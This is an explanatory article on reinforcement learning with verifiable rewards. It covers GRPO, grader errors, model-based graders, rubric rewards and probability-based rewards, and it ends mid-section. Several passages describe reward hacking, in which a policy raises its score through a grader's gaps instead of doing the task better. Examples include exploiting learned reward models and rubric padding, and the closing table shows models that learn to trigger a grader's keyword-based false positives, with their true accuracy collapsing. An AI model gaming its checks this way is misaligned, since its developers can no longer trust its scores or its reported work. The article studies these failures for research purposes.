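# The limits of verifiable-reward reinforcement learning outside mathematics and code

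## What is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and why does it suit mathematics and code?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a large language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts the same task several times, and the program marks each attempt right or wrong, so no person has to read them. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers apply RLVR late, to a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and, usually, to follow instructions. It is a large part of how they build "reasoning models", which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

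Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two small examples. In the first, the model must find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It can use any method as long as it puts its final answer in a marked box. A few lines of code extract the boxed number, compare it with 77, and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the second, the model must write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The checking code runs the function on three inputs with known outputs (for instance, 10 should give 55) and returns 1 only if all three results are correct.

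The *policy* is the model being trained. The *grader* is whatever turns a response into a reward, though many papers call it a "verifier". A *rule-based grader* works by fixed rules, such as matching strings or running tests, and the *reference answer* is the trusted answer it compares a response with (77, here). A *verifiable reward* is one that a computer works out by checking a response against an answer key, a test or a rule.

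### The training loop

Each round starts with the policy writing several responses to one prompt. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the responses differ, often in their final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes drawing 16 responses to each of 32 questions per training step. The grader scores every response 0 or 1. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters so that responses that scored above the average for their prompt become more probable and the others less. The cycle then repeats, often on the same questions. Lambert mentions runs that go over a few problems hundreds or thousands of times.

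The policy doesn't need to see worked solutions. It learns only from scores on its own answers, so it must sometimes produce a correct one before training can improve it. Several teams therefore test each prompt before training and keep those their model solves roughly 20 to 80 percent of the time, according to *Lecture 5*, Lambert's 2026 overview of reasoning models.

The size of each push comes from a formula. A widely used one belongs to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, proposed for training on mathematics. For a group of G responses to one prompt, with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of response i is

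A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger number pushes harder.

If three of eight responses are correct, the rewards are three 1s and five 0s, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about −0.77. The advantages always add up to zero under this formula.

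A *false positive* is a bad response that the grader rewards. If the grader also accepts a fourth response that is wrong, the four 1s and four 0s have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so all four accepted responses get +1. The wrong response should have had −0.77, but training reinforces it as strongly as the three correct ones. Nothing later in the loop corrects this, because the update has no other information about quality. A *false negative* is a good response that the grader rejects. If the grader rejects one of the three correct responses and makes no other mistake, the remaining two get about +1.73 each, while the rejected one gets −0.58, the same as the wrong responses.

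A false positive has the largest effect on a hard prompt. If all eight responses are wrong, a perfect grader gives each a reward of 0, so every reward equals the mean and the group has no effect on the policy. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If the grader mistakenly accepts one of the eight, that response gets an advantage of about +2.65, roughly twice what a correct response received in the first example, and the group contains no correct response that would also be reinforced. Gupta and Joshi (2026) state the general point in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors: "GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives."

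GRPO limits each update in two ways. It calculates the ratio of a response's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated it, and stops crediting further movement once that ratio leaves a narrow range. It also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a fixed earlier copy of itself. Both limits apply whether or not the grader was right. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict a response's expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory but requires sampling more responses.

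### A check in place of a preference

Most of RLVR's machinery comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made ChatGPT possible. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers then train a *reward model*, usually a second language model, to predict those choices, and train the policy against the reward model's score. Lambert illustrates the difference with a prompt that asks for an explanation of opportunity cost. A good explanation is clear, accurate and complete, but it has no final number to check. The score is an estimate of what people would prefer, based on a limited set of comparisons, whereas checking a boxed number against 77 requires no such estimate.

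Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards differs from reinforcement learning with a learned reward model in its grader. The rest of the training loop, including the algorithm, can stay the same. Shao and colleagues first ran GRPO with a learned reward model, and *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used PPO with verifiable rewards.

The kind of reward does affect how long developers are willing to train. A policy trained for long enough against a learned score tends to produce responses that score well without being good. This is *grader exploitation*, which many papers call "reward hacking". Training raises the reward through the grader's errors or gaps, not through better responses. Guo and colleagues ruled out learned reward models for mathematics, code and logic because they had seen large-scale training exploit them. They trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero,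 on rules alone for 10,400 steps. They had no rules for general helpfulness and safety, so they used reward models, but only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage, because they found that more steps could lead to exploitation. The two runs differ in much besides the reward, so the gap between 10,400 and 400 steps doesn't measure the reward's effect, but it is a fair sign of how far the developers trusted each kind of grader.

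Lambert and colleagues tried adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward only on grade-school mathematics, where it did not help and the results were noisier than with the verifiable reward alone. Still, developers now commonly combine checks, preference scores and rubrics (lists of weighted criteria for a prompt), and Lambert describes the clean split between RLHF and RLVR as a teaching device that seldom matches real training.

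### Where the method came from

Rewarding correct answers is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and researchers had tried versions of it on language models since 2022. The Tülu 3 project at the Allen Institute for AI named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in November 2024. The team first planned to use "ground truth" instead of "verifiable", but as Lambert explains, many different programs can pass the same unit test. The method therefore needs a way to check answers, but it doesn't always need a single true answer.

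Lambert and colleagues trained on 29,946 prompts, none of which involved code. Half were mathematics problems, and the other half were ordinary instructions with an added constraint that a program could test, such as a required word count. The method was therefore used slightly beyond mathematics and code from the start. The gains were modest. On the team's 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 84.3 to 87.6 percent, while the average over six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

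The large effects appeared when the training was scaled up. OpenAI's o1 appeared in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and the rest of the industry soon followed. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a model that had only learned to predict text, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

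### What mathematics and code supply

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, explains why the method suits mathematics and code by the gap between solving a problem and checking a solution. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. For competition problems and programming exercises, the gap exists largely because someone wrote an answer key or a set of test cases in advance, which lets a computer check any number of attempts at almost no cost. Training needs this because it involves so many attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps at 512 responses a step, which comes to about 5.3 million graded responses, far more than anyone would pay people to mark.

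Many tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. In Wei's other example, anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

Wei also proposes, as a "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. "Law" seems too strong a word, because his main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and AI has gone on to solve them. As he notes, a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular. This selection effect leaves open how well models learn tasks that nobody could turn into a benchmark. The weaker claim that easy, accurate checking helps training a great deal looks safe.

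The method suits only some mathematics problems. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, examined real exam questions and found that only 60.3 percent of the reference answers in mathematics were single numbers or expressions that a rule could match fairly easily. Across a wider range of subjects, the share was 45.4 percent. Reports that the method works for mathematics therefore mostly concern problems with a short final answer.

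An easy check is of little use unless it measures what the designers want. The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises, and the *target quality* is the property that the designers want and hope the proxy reward tracks. For the sum of the primes below 20, the two nearly coincide, because the designers want the right total and the grader checks the total. Errors occur in edge cases. A grader that matches strings may give a false negative by rejecting "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". The three Fibonacci tests allow a false positive, because a function that only returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10 passes all of them without computing any Fibonacci numbers. A programmer who notices this can block that particular trick by testing a few more inputs.

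Whether a grader's verdict counts as an error depends on what the designers want to reward. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a policy that reaches a right answer through faulty steps. Rewarding that answer is correct if the designers want right answers, but a false positive if they want valid reasoning. The designers therefore have to define the target before anyone can count the grader's mistakes, and for a sum or a sorting function they can do this in one sentence.

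For other kinds of work, building a dependable reward can be most of the difficulty. Guo and colleagues concede that this is hard for tasks such as writing. Where they had no reliable signal, they used examples from human annotators and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. In *What is RLVR?*, the preface to a 2026 reference book on the method, Kyars calls writing "extremely unverifiable" and says he dictated the first seven chapters for that reason instead of leaving them to a model. Harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness are also hard to verify. A reply to a worried question about medication has no reference answer to check against, and two careful readers may disagree about whether it is harmless. A person, or a model in a person's place, has to judge, and training will reinforce whatever that judge accepts, as it reinforced the fourth response in the worked example.

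## What stands in for an answer key when there is none?

Developers have tried four main substitutes for an answer that is easy to match. A rule can check a surface property of the response, such as its format. A model can compare the response with a reference answer, or grade it against a rubric for that prompt. The policy's own probabilities can supply the reward, with no separate grader. The comparison and probability methods still need a reference answer, but it no longer has to be short or in a standard form.

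### Rules for surface properties

A program can check whether a response has fewer than 200 words, ends with a boxed answer or contains a phrase typical of a refusal. The check needs no subject knowledge or reference answer. If the user asked for fewer than 200 words, the rule measures exactly what the designers want, as with the word counts in Tülu 3. More often, developers add such a rule to another reward to keep responses readable by the main grader. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 10 points off any response that lacked the phrase "the final answer is", and found that smaller penalties made training less stable.

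Surface rules do much worse as a measure of correctness. Su and colleagues tried rewarding word overlap, the number of distinct words shared by a response and the reference answer divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. A correct answer with an explanation scores low because the extra words enlarge the denominator. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, answered 43.4 percent of a set of school mathematics questions correctly. After training on word overlap, it scored between 41.7 and 46.2 percent, depending on the algorithm. Training with a cruder rule, which gave 1 if the reference answer appeared in the response and 0 otherwise, raised its score to between 56.5 and 58.5 percent.

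### Comparing a response with a reference answer

A model-based grader can accept a right answer in a form that nobody anticipated. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a physics question whose reference answer is 4.9 J. A rule-based grader rejected the response 4.9 N·m, which is the same amount of work, but the paper's model-based grader accepted it.

Su and colleagues needed such a grader because their reference answers in mathematics averaged 34 to 54 words, often with reasoning mixed in. Their grader takes the question, the last line of the response and the reference answer, and outputs a verdict of 1 or 0. The reward can be the verdict or the probability the grader assigns to a verdict of 1, in which case a doubtful match might earn 0.6 instead of a full point. To get a grader small enough to run with little compute, they had a 72-billion-parameter model,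 Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, grade 160,000 responses, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce its verdicts.

Training with this grader raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 43.4 to 63.0 percent on school mathematics, and from 15.0 to 31.2 percent on college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. The best result with a rule on the college questions was 26.3 percent. The graded score helped only on the college questions, and only with two of the three algorithms. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy on the college set fell from 26.2 to 16.9 percent with the rule and rose from 30.8 to 35.0 percent with the model as grader.

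Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the final tests. If it makes systematic errors, the small grader probably learned them, the policy could have learned to exploit them, and the test would not reveal them. Two checks make a large error less likely. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.86). *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2026), the final version of the paper, also reports high agreement between strong models and human evaluators when a reference answer is available.

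That version also leads with a 7-billion-parameter model beating Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by 8.6 points. The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the small model had trained on questions from the same exam collection as the test questions and the large one had not. Training the small model to imitate the reference answers, with no reinforcement learning, had already brought it to 23.1 percent on the college questions, just above the large model's 22.6.

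Ma and colleagues worked at a larger scale, collecting questions with short answers from web pages. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, attempt each question eight times, then dropped those it always got right because they were too easy and those it always got wrong because they were probably faulty. About 230,000 questions remained, in subjects from physics to finance. They trained a grader with only 1.5 billion parameters on Gemini's verdicts, and it writes out some reasoning before it answers true or false. In a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, this grader accepted 78.7 percent, while a rule-based grader accepted 22.2 percent. The sample contained no answers that Gemini had rejected, so the comparison measures false negatives but not false positives.

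On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 47.7 to 58.9 percent and the 14-billion-parameter version from 53.3 to 66.6. These gains don't depend on a judge's opinion, because the test has an answer key. (For the mathematics tests, GPT-4o decided whether answers matched.) But much of the gain would have come without the new grader. When Ma and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, for 120 steps with each kind of grader, its MMLU-Pro score rose from 51.6 percent to 58.1 with the rule-based grader and 60.1 with the model-based one. The wide range of questions seems to have mattered more than the grading method.

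Graders of this kind have since improved. *AutoVerifier* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 93.05 percent over four benchmarks, higher than earlier rule-based, model-based and tool-using graders. But it only decides whether two answers to the same question are equivalent. When several quite different replies would be good, a mismatch with the reference is weak evidence that a reply is bad.

### Marking against a rubric

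A rubric replaces the single reference answer with a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula turns the marks into a reward:

score = (weights of positive criteria met + weights of negative criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

A negative criterion describes a fault, and its weight enters the formula without the minus sign. Suppose that somebody who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. An invented rubric for this prompt might be:

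- +5: warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding
- +3: advises asking a doctor or pharmacist about another painkiller
- +2: lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care
- −4: suggests changing the warfarin dose without medical advice

The absolute weights add up to 14. A response that gives the warning and the advice, and leaves the dose unchanged, scores (5 + 3 + 4) / 14, or 0.86. A padded version that also lists the signs of bleeding scores 14/14, or 1.0. Adding the false claim that a large glass of water flushes warfarin out of the body doesn't lower that score, because no criterion covers it. In a GRPO group that contains both responses, the padded one gets the higher advantage. Measuring how far policies learn to use such gaps requires experiments on training against rubrics.

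An empty response scores 4/14, or 0.29, for avoiding the fault. Under GRPO, this does no harm if every response in the group avoids the fault, because the 4/14 raises each reward and the group mean equally.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that the checkable rewards of mathematics are a special case of this formula. A rubric with a single criterion, "the final answer matches the reference", weighted at 1, gives the same 0 or 1 as a rule-based grader. Adding criteria allows partial credit and covers more kinds of quality, but someone has to choose the criteria.

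### What physicians agree on

OpenAI's 2025 benchmark HealthBench is the main source of expert rubrics in this research. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and the model being tested writes the next reply in each. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a later medical benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, almost ten per conversation, which add points for merits and subtract them for faults.

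OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks each criterion as "met" or "not met". Its macro-F1 against physicians' marks is 0.709, where 1 is perfect agreement and the two labels count equally however often each occurs. *EvidenceAgentBench* describes this as close to the agreement between physicians.

That makes GPT-4.1 a reasonable substitute for a physician, but physicians often disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases in the benchmark's agreement data. It also cites the original evaluation, which found agreement of 55 to 75 percent, both between physicians and between physicians and the model. The two figures evidently count agreement differently. The data cover only 34 widely shared criteria, and agreement could be higher or lower on the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

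Disagreement among experts limits how much a better judge can help. When a grader compares an answer of 77 with a key of 77, only one verdict is right, and a more careful grader will find it. But if two physicians disagree about whether a reply asked for enough context, no verdict will satisfy both, and training pushes the policy towards whichever view the judge takes.

### Where the criteria come from

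Paying physicians to write a rubric for every training prompt is too expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues used models instead. For each of about 20,000 medical prompts, GPT-4o turned a reference answer into criteria labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. OpenAI's o3-mini did the same for about 20,000 science prompts.

One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, to avoid overcorrection. The rubric therefore makes recommending about 150 an essential criterion. A response that recommended 100 would fail this criterion, however well it defended the figure. The rubric also gives credit for showing the calculation and explaining the caution, but on the dose it is as strict as the reference answer it is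 based on.

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of getting a reward from a rubric. The policy was again Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on 16 responses per prompt, and the judge was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion separately and a program computes the weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall criteria. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. The implicit version did better overall. It is less transparent, but unlike a weighted sum, it lets the judge take points off for a false statement that no criterion mentions.

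Gunjal and colleagues' main result is a relative gain of up to 31 percent on HealthBench from training with rubrics rather than on a judge's overall score. That judge saw no reference answer, whereas the rubrics drew on one. The gains over a judge that did see the reference answer were "small but consistent". Another experiment helps separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the reference answers. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts that already had physicians' rubrics and tested on 1,000 others.

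| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, giving it a rubric written without one added 8.1, and giving it both added 12.0. They conclude that even their weakest rubric "significantly surpasses" scoring against a reference, but that rests on a difference of 0.3 points. Their stronger finding is that model-written rubrics did about as well as physicians' rubrics, provided the model had an expert's answer to work from. This still requires an expert, but only to write one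 good answer per prompt instead of a full list of criteria. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

GPT-4o mini graded both the training and the HealthBench test. The test criteria came from physicians, so the evaluation is not circular, but a policy that had learned what this judge tends to mark as "met" would have gained on both. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, is less prone to this problem. The relative gain over the plain overall score on that test was up to 7 percent.

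Changing the details of the rubrics had a modest effect. Using only essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2 to 34.9 percent, but dropping the pitfalls left it at 37.2 and dropping the importance labels raised it to 38.8. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. Inconsistent wording may also have contributed. In published examples from their data, one pitfall describes the fault ("Does not mention the risks") and another describes the correct behaviour ("must not incorrectly assume"), yet both carry a weight of −1. They say that in training they phrased pitfalls positively, so that avoiding the fault earns credit, but a rubric that mixed the two forms would reward some of the faults it was meant to discourage.

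Other work supports the idea that criteria make a judge more accurate. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark with model-written rubrics, a rubric-based grader's scores correlated at 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a judge without a rubric. Agreement on individual criteria was 0.76 in macro-F1, below the 0.89 between human raters. Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes one project that used exact checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, and got better results than with either alone. It also describes a project that used rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning steps in mathematics.

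### Using the policy's own probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so a program can calculate how likely the model is to write a given answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this probability as the reward in a method called VeriFree. The model being trained writes out its reasoning. A program then puts the reference answer where the model's own answer would go and calculates the probability the model assigns to it, given that reasoning. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely gets a higher reward.

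The method follows from the ordinary reward for exact matches. Call the question x, the reasoning z, the policy's answer y and the reference answer y*. If the reward is 1 when y = y* and 0 otherwise, its expected value for a given piece of reasoning is

E[reward | x, z] = 1 × P(y = y* | x, z) + 0 × P(y ≠ y* | x, z) = P(y* | x, z)

Suppose that after some reasoning, the policy has a 70 percent chance of writing the reference answer. Ordinary training samples one answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0, depending partly on luck. VeriFree gives a reward of 0.7 every time, which keeps the same average with less noise. It also doesn't need a second model in memory to judge answers.

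The equivalence holds only if a single string is correct. If the reference answer is "8/5", reasoning that leads the model to write "1.6" gets little reward. Zhou and colleagues limited the problem by training only on questions with answers shorter than seven tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which left about 61,000 questions. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 59.8 to 67.2 percent, compared with 65.9 percent when the same training used Ma and colleagues' grader. At 1.7 billion parameters, the two methods scored almost the same, at 46.9 and 47.0 percent. The tests were multiple choice except in mathematics, where a rule-based program compared the answers.

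Longer answers are also harder to score, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and one unlikely word can make that product very small. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, compare a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 to another with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference that a synonym could cause. The averages are almost the same, at 0.54 and 0.55, so RLPR uses the average. It then subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so that the policy gets no reward for an answer it would have found likely anyway. When Yu and colleagues used the product instead of the average, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science questions, fell from 55.4 to 33.5 percent.

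RLPR raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score across seven benchmarks from 40.9 to 53.6 percent. Ma and colleagues' model averaged 52.0 and a policy trained with a rule-based grader averaged 52.6, so RLPR beat the simple rule by one point. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was nearly four points. VeriFree averaged only 49.4 in this comparison, although it had matched or beaten a model-based grader in its developers' own tests. Yu and colleagues had to reproduce it on a different base model, and small differences between these methods probably depend a good deal on who runs them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct graded much of the evaluation, and GPT-4.1 graded the harder benchmarks.

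Yu and colleagues also compared the rewards with human judgments of eight responses to each of 50 mathematical and 50 general questions. They measured how often each reward ranked a correct response above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. A rule-based grader scored 0.95 on the mathematical questions and 0.61 on the general ones, while Ma and colleagues' grader scored 0.92 and 0.69. RLPR's reward beat the rule-based grader on the general questions and Ma and colleagues' grader on both sets, even when a model with half a billion parameters supplied the probabilities. The sample is small, but human labels are rare in this literature.

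Tang and colleagues extended the approach furthest beyond short answers, applying it to mathematical proofs. Their method, JEPO, aims to raise the logarithm of the reference answer's average probability across all the reasoning that the policy might produce. That quantity can't be computed directly during training, so JEPO raises a lower bound on it, the average of the logarithms. If one piece of reasoning gives the reference answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the logarithm of the average is −0.69, while the average of the logarithms is −1.20. Using several pieces of reasoning at once to compute the bound narrows this gap.

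JEPO also trains the policy to write the reference answer after whatever reasoning it has produced. Zhou and colleagues object that this can reinforce a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer. If the reasoning ends with seven apples and the correct answer is six, the policy learns to write "6" anyway. Consistent with this objection, Tang and colleagues found that JEPO worked better on short-answer mathematics when they gave this training a very small weight. VeriFree does the same kind of training but scales it by the reference answer's probability, so bad reasoning has little effect.

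On MATH, a set of competition problems, JEPO roughly matched training with an exact checker, using Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. On a harder collection, where at least 40 percent of the answers could not be checked by a program, the result depended on how the answers were marked. When the exact checker marked them, scores rose faster for the model trained with that checker. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model used a majority of five votes to re-mark the answers the checker had rejected, JEPO scored slightly higher.

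For proofs, Tang and colleagues measured the probability that the policy assigned to the reference proofs in a test set. They did not grade the policy's own proofs because they considered even leading models unreliable at judging long proofs. JEPO raised this probability more than plain imitation of the proofs did, but a policy can assign a higher probability to a good proof without being able to write a valid one. Most of the improvement came from the component of JEPO that imitates the reference text.

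Open-ended advice would be even harder for these methods to handle. A reference reply to the warfarin question might run to 150 words, and a doctor could give the same advice in thousands of other ways. The reward would measure how well the policy's reasoning predicts the reference wording, but would not score the reply the policy would have sent to the patient.

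## When does a grader's mistake ruin training?

All the graders described so far make mistakes, but training often works anyway. Some mistakes only slow training down, while others, even if rare at first, leave the policy worse than it was at the start. The outcome depends more on whether the policy can learn to cause the grader's errors than on how often they occur.

### When errors are random

The simplest theory assumes that a grader's errors depend only on whether a response is right. The grader accepts every wrong response with the same probability, the false-positive rate (FP), and rejects every right one with the same probability, the false-negative rate (FN). A right response then earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference between them is

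J = (1 − FN) − FP = 1 − FP − FN

GRPO learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt, so random grading errors shrink its signal to J times the original size. J is the rate at which the grader accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones, so it equals 1 for a perfect grader.

In the earlier group of eight responses, three were correct. If the grader accepts 20 percent of wrong responses and rejects 10 percent of right ones, J is 0.7. A right response earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the group mean is (3 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.2) / 8, or 0.4625. The right responses are then 0.4375 above the mean, exactly 70 percent of the 0.625 they would have with a perfect grader. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which the errors also change, so the final figure is closer to 68 percent.

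Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this to a whole training run. In their simplest case, if p is the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly, GRPO changes it at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly J, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, p falls towards zero and the errors cost only time. At J = 0.5, for example, training needs roughly twice as many steps. If J is zero, the grader accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and the policy drifts without improving. If J is below zero, the grader favours wrong responses and training makes the policy steadily worse.

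Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems while flipping the unit tests' pass/fail results at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of new problems.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
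| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results follow the predicted order, and the drop below zero is large. But the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so it is unclear whether the noisier ones would have caught up with the clean one.

The two runs at J = 0.3 also differed, with the one that had false positives doing worse. The standard deviation of the rewards probably explains part of this. When only 12.8 percent of responses are right, a grader that accepts 70 percent of the wrong ones produces rewards with a larger standard deviation than one whose errors are all false negatives. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves a gap of about 0.68 between right and wrong responses with the first grader, compared with 1.56 with the second.

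The prediction that errors only slow training also assumes that nothing limits how far the policy can move. When GRPO's penalty for drifting from an earlier copy is included, accuracy in Rad and colleagues' equations settles at a level that depends on J, so a noisier grader leaves the policy less accurate however long it trains. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with such a penalty and a fixed training budget, in which random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

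### How much noise a policy can survive

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, report that training can tolerate a surprisingly high rate of grading errors. They picked 40 percent of the training questions at random and reversed the rewards for every response to them, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. This makes both error rates 0.4 and J only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from about 5 percent to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 75.9 percent when all rewards were correct. When they reversed half the rewards, which makes J zero, training failed.

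Lv and colleagues suspected that wrong answers often come with useful reasoning. To test this, they stopped grading answers and instead rewarded the policy for using any of 40 stock phrases typical of careful reasoning. Accuracy peaked at 70.2 percent, then fell because the policy kept reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer. Since a reward that ignores the answer can bring this model to 70 percent on this test, reaching 72 percent with a badly corrupted reward is less impressive than it sounds.

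Qwen models' results on this test warrant caution for another reason. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. The theory predicts no gain from random rewards. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, the same model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of the set, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the Qwen model had seen many of the problems before. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain from random rewards this prior exposure explains.

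Llama 3.1 8B was also far less tolerant of noise. Its training collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30 percent of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes such differences to how well a model already handles the type of task, and reports that unreliable rewards failed on hard logic puzzles for Qwen as well as Llama. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes experiments that replaced reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the answers were corrupt, while Llama models tended to earn high rewards in training but do worse on new problems. A policy's tolerance of a bad grader therefore depends a good deal on what it could do before training, which J does not measure.

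### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of grader error. A *random error* is unrelated to the question or the response, except for whether the response is right. A *systematic error* depends on some other feature of the question or response, such as the answer's format. A policy may learn to cause a systematic error but not a random one. If the systematic error is a false positive, the policy can earn the reward without doing the task. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that feature.

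Egashira and colleagues trained models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can always work out the right total, so they could start with a perfect grader, add one error at a time, and follow the policy's true accuracy as well as its reward. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6 percent of the sums right and OLMo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, got 16.2 percent. After 500 steps the results were:

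| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right total | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

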